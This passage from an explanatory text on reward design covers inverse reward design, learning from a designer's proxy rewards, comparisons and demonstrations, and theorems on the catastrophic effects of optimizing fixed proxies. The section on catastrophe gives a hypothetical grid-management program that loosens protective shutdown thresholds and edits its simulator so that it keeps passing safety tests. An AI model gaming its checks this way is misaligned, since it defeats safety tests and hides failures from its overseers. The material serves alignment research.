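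These experiments test the robot's inference but not the assumption about designers, because no person wrote the proxies. The researchers drew them at random in the first two conditions and built them in the other two from fixed rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

### The designer, the features and too much caution

The model of the designer discards some information she may have meant to give. Suppose she knows that other gardens have flowerbeds and deliberately writes a weight of −10. Like a weight of 0, this has no effect in training, so the robot's belief stays at one half for each hypothesis. She can avoid this by adding a flowerbed to the training garden, where the weight would change the robot's behaviour. But she would have to think of flowerbeds to do so, whereas the method is meant to handle things she forgets.

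The inference also depends on which proxies we assume she considered. If nine proxies had led over the lawn for every one that led along the pavement, the same choice would have raised the probability of a lawn weight of −3 to 0.92 instead of 0.77. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple, and they propose studying real designers and allowing for systematic mistakes.

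Another objection is that the true reward has to be among the candidates. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum of them would express Alice's wishes about terrain. The raw-observation condition partly addresses this, since the robot avoided lava without a lava feature, but a linear reward over the 50 numbers in that condition could still separate lava from the rest. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) proves a related result, that a robot learning from a person's orders can keep making mistakes indefinitely if its model omits something the person cares about.

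Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good things it has never seen, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will have to ask the designer. In the flowerbed example, the cautious robot always loses two minutes. If it asked first, it would lose one minute when the weight is 0 and two when it is −10, or 1.5 on average. Asking saves an average of half a minute per delivery, so if the robot passes that bed every day, the time saved soon exceeds the time taken to ask one short question.

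### Proxies, comparisons and demonstrations in one formula

When the designer has only two proxies to choose from, the formula for P(v | w) becomes the logistic function of β times the difference in expected true reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model, applied to two distributions over trajectories instead of two clips. The designer's choice is therefore noisy evidence that the distribution the chosen proxy induces in training is at least as good as the other's.

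Because these distributions can involve chance, the choice can reveal more than a ranking of trajectories. For example, if one proxy makes the lawn robot pick PP or LL with equal probability and another makes it take LP, the choice between these proxies helps distinguish an owner who counts crossings from one who counts damage.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this to other kinds of feedback. A person picks an option c from a set, and each option stands for a distribution over trajectories. If U(c) is the expected reward of that distribution, the person picks c with probability

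exp(β U(c)) / Σ exp(β U(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options.

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | All trajectories the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | That trajectory |
| Proxy reward | All proxies the person could have written | The behaviour it produces in training |

A robot can then combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. The formula needs only a utility for whole trajectories, so it covers the same-route owner, who has no Markov reward. However, if she writes a proxy that produces LL, a robot that considers only weighted sums of lawn and pavement trips will wrongly infer that she likes lawns.

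The formula is only an approximation for the damage-first owner, since no utility function represents her preferences. A very large weight on damage might explain all her choices in training, but a robot using that weight would still damage the lawn if that saved enough time.

The owner with no exchange rate between time and damage cannot express this through the formula, which treats her arbitrary choices as evidence of a rate. Suppose she chooses at random between proxies that produce PP and LL, where LL saves two minutes but does four units of damage. The robot considers two hypotheses: a unit of damage is as bad as two minutes, or as bad as a quarter of a minute. With β = 1 and equal priors, the robot becomes 79 per cent confident in the higher rate if she picks PP, and more than 99 per cent confident in the lower rate if she picks LL.

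### A separate proxy for each environment

A designer who tests a robot in several environments often finds that a change which fixes its behaviour in one spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let her write a separate proxy for each environment. The robot applies the likelihood of inverse reward design to each proxy and multiplies the results:

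P(w | v₁, …, vₙ) ∝ P(w) P(v₁ | w) ⋯ P(vₙ | w).

For example, the owner's proxy for one garden might show how she trades time against lawn damage, and her proxy for another might show how she trades time against trampled flowers. Neither proxy has to be right about both trade-offs. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that she writes each proxy from scratch. If she reuses her first proxy for the second garden because it happens to work there, the robot may count one judgement twice.

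Ratner and colleagues tested this with people recruited online, who used sliders to set the weights. In one study, 30 people designed rewards for five grid maps. In another, 60 people designed them for a simulated robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Each participant designed both a separate reward for each environment and a single reward for all of them.

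On average over the two studies, separate design took 51.4 per cent less time, and the resulting behaviour lost 69.8 per cent less true reward in new environments. Participants also found it easier. Part of the gain might have come from treating the proxy reward as evidence rather than from writing several proxies, so the researchers applied the same inference to the single reward, and separate design still did significantly better.

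In further studies on grid maps with five kinds of terrain in total, the method had a clear advantage when each map contained three or four of them. When each map contained only two, the trade-offs were easy with or without it, and when each contained all five, every map was as hard as the whole problem. Separate design saved a significant amount of time when there were five maps, but not when there were three, seven or nine.

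Designers took longer to write rewards for maps on which few rewards produced the right behaviour. But designing for these maps led to better behaviour in new environments, because a reward that worked on such a map was more likely to be close to the true one.

The studies asked participants to reproduce a target trajectory so that everyone would work towards the same goal. Real designers also have to decide what good behaviour looks like.

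### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

A designer's final proxy reward shows which behaviour she considers best in training, but little about how she ranks the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a program that buys plane tickets. Alice likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, the best choice is a $7 nonstop flight, and she adjusts her reward until the program picks it. Because the program never picked an overnight flight by mistake, she forgets to penalize them, and it later buys one.

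In their method, Alice chooses between a few rewards at a time. In one question, both rewards ignore stops. The agent would buy a $6 overnight flight under one and an $8 daytime flight under the other. Neither is the flight she wants, but her choice of the daytime flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain given her true reward. The subtraction lowers the score of questions whose answers are unpredictable only because Alice would be guessing. In another version, the program fixes most of the weights and asks her to set one or a few of the others, for example with sliders.

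Mindermann and colleagues tested this on choices among 100 flights and on a grid with 20 hot or cold objects, using simulated designers who answered according to the model. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing more informative questions improved the results further.

The program could also learn complicated rewards, some with hundreds of interactions between features, from questions that used only weighted sums of features. A version that wrongly assumed the true reward was also a weighted sum became confident but behaved badly in the test environments. Such errors can undermine worst-case planning, which protects the robot only while its beliefs include the true reward.

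None of these questions helps with the flowerbed if the training garden doesn't have one. All the rewards on offer then produce the same behaviour towards flowerbeds, so Alice's choices give the program no information about them. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that the program might design new training environments as well as questions.

### Checking a written reward against a ranking

A designer can also check a proxy before using it, by comparing it with someone's preferences between trajectories. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, study a score for this purpose:

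(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and Y the pairs that only the person ties. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Here it is for the six pairs of lawn trajectories:

| Owner | Written reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
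| Fewest crossings | −1 per crossing | 1 |
| Same route | −1 per crossing | 0 |
| Same route | 1 for repeating the last route | 1 |
| Damage first | −1 per crossing | 1 |

The score shows that the reward is unsuitable for the same-route owner. The reward is also unsuitable for the damage-first owner, but the score doesn't show this because it depends only on how the reward orders trajectories, not on how it ranks gambles between them.

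Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people who work with reinforcement learning to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad between two flags. All 11 saw 15 pairs of clips, an expert's preference for each pair, and the total reward of each clip under their current weights. Six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts if the designer had seen the score and 20 per cent if not, a statistically significant difference. Designers who saw the score also reported a 30 per cent lower mental workload.

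However, the groups were very small. The published mean and standard error for the five people without the score imply that one of them wrote a reward that succeeded nearly every time and the other four wrote rewards that almost never did. If one more person in that group had written a successful reward, the group's average would have doubled. The score also saved little work. People adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

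The researchers therefore also trained rewards to maximize a smooth version of the score. The usual Bradley–Terry loss grows without limit as the reward contradicts an answer more strongly, so a few answers that the reward can't fit may have a large effect, whereas the new loss levels off. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers used 1,429 preferences for faster laps to learn how heavily to reward progress along the track. The Bradley–Terry loss gave a weight of 0.5 and the new loss gave 7. The resulting agents averaged 277.7 and 270.7 seconds per lap, respectively. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, the new loss did somewhat better on average, but the difference wasn't significant.

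### When optimizing a fixed proxy is catastrophic

If a proxy reward is slightly wrong, a more capable agent may do more harm than a weaker one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which this happens with almost any fixed reward for outcomes. In their example, a program that manages an electricity grid earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator to keep passing the tests.

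Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They call an agent's performance catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold somewhere between those of the two robots.

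Their main theorem concerns how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. The number of bits is at least

D / p.

For each outcome, there is some probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. Here p is the highest of these probabilities. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and is roughly the amount of information needed to identify one safe outcome. Since that outcome may be impossible, the proxy also has to identify about 1/p alternatives.

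Whether this is too much information depends on the assumed probabilities. In a simple version of the model, suppose that one outcome in a hundred is safe, that each is attainable with a probability of one in a billion, and that the agent must end up safe 90 per cent of the time. D is then about 5.5 bits, and the bound is 5.5 billion bits, or about 0.7 gigabytes. That is a lot for one designer to supply but small for a modern dataset. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by assuming that identifying a single outcome could take terabytes, which requires safe outcomes to be almost unimaginably rare.

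The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. In the lawn example, though, a few weights determine the value of every trajectory. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with the same reward, and argue that about as many alternatives would still be needed. But they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. An agent can easily reach a broad group, such as every outcome in which the flowerbed survives, because it needs to attain only one member. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how far human preferences follow general patterns.

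The paper's last theorem offers a way to use an imperfect proxy. If the agent must stay close to harmless random behaviour, even a proxy with very little information can do better than that behaviour, provided the proxy is the right one and the limit on how far the agent can depart from that behaviour is set correctly. Developers already do something similar when they penalize a language model for moving away from its original policy or stop its training early.

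If the main theorem's assumptions held, inverse reward design alone would not avoid its conclusion. A robot that plans with the average reward under its beliefs maximizes one fixed reward. A robot that assumes the worst case for each trajectory also maximizes a fixed function, the lowest value that any of its candidate rewards gives that trajectory. The theorem no longer applies if the robot keeps learning what the designer wants while it works, by asking her or watching how she reacts. Marklund and colleagues leave open when this would be enough to prevent catastrophe.

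Hadfield-Menell reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He proves that, under general conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits some of what a person cares about leads to arbitrarily large losses when the omitted things share resources with the things the proxy rewards. The remedies he identifies are to limit the agent's effect on the world and to let the person revise the proxy while the agent is acting.
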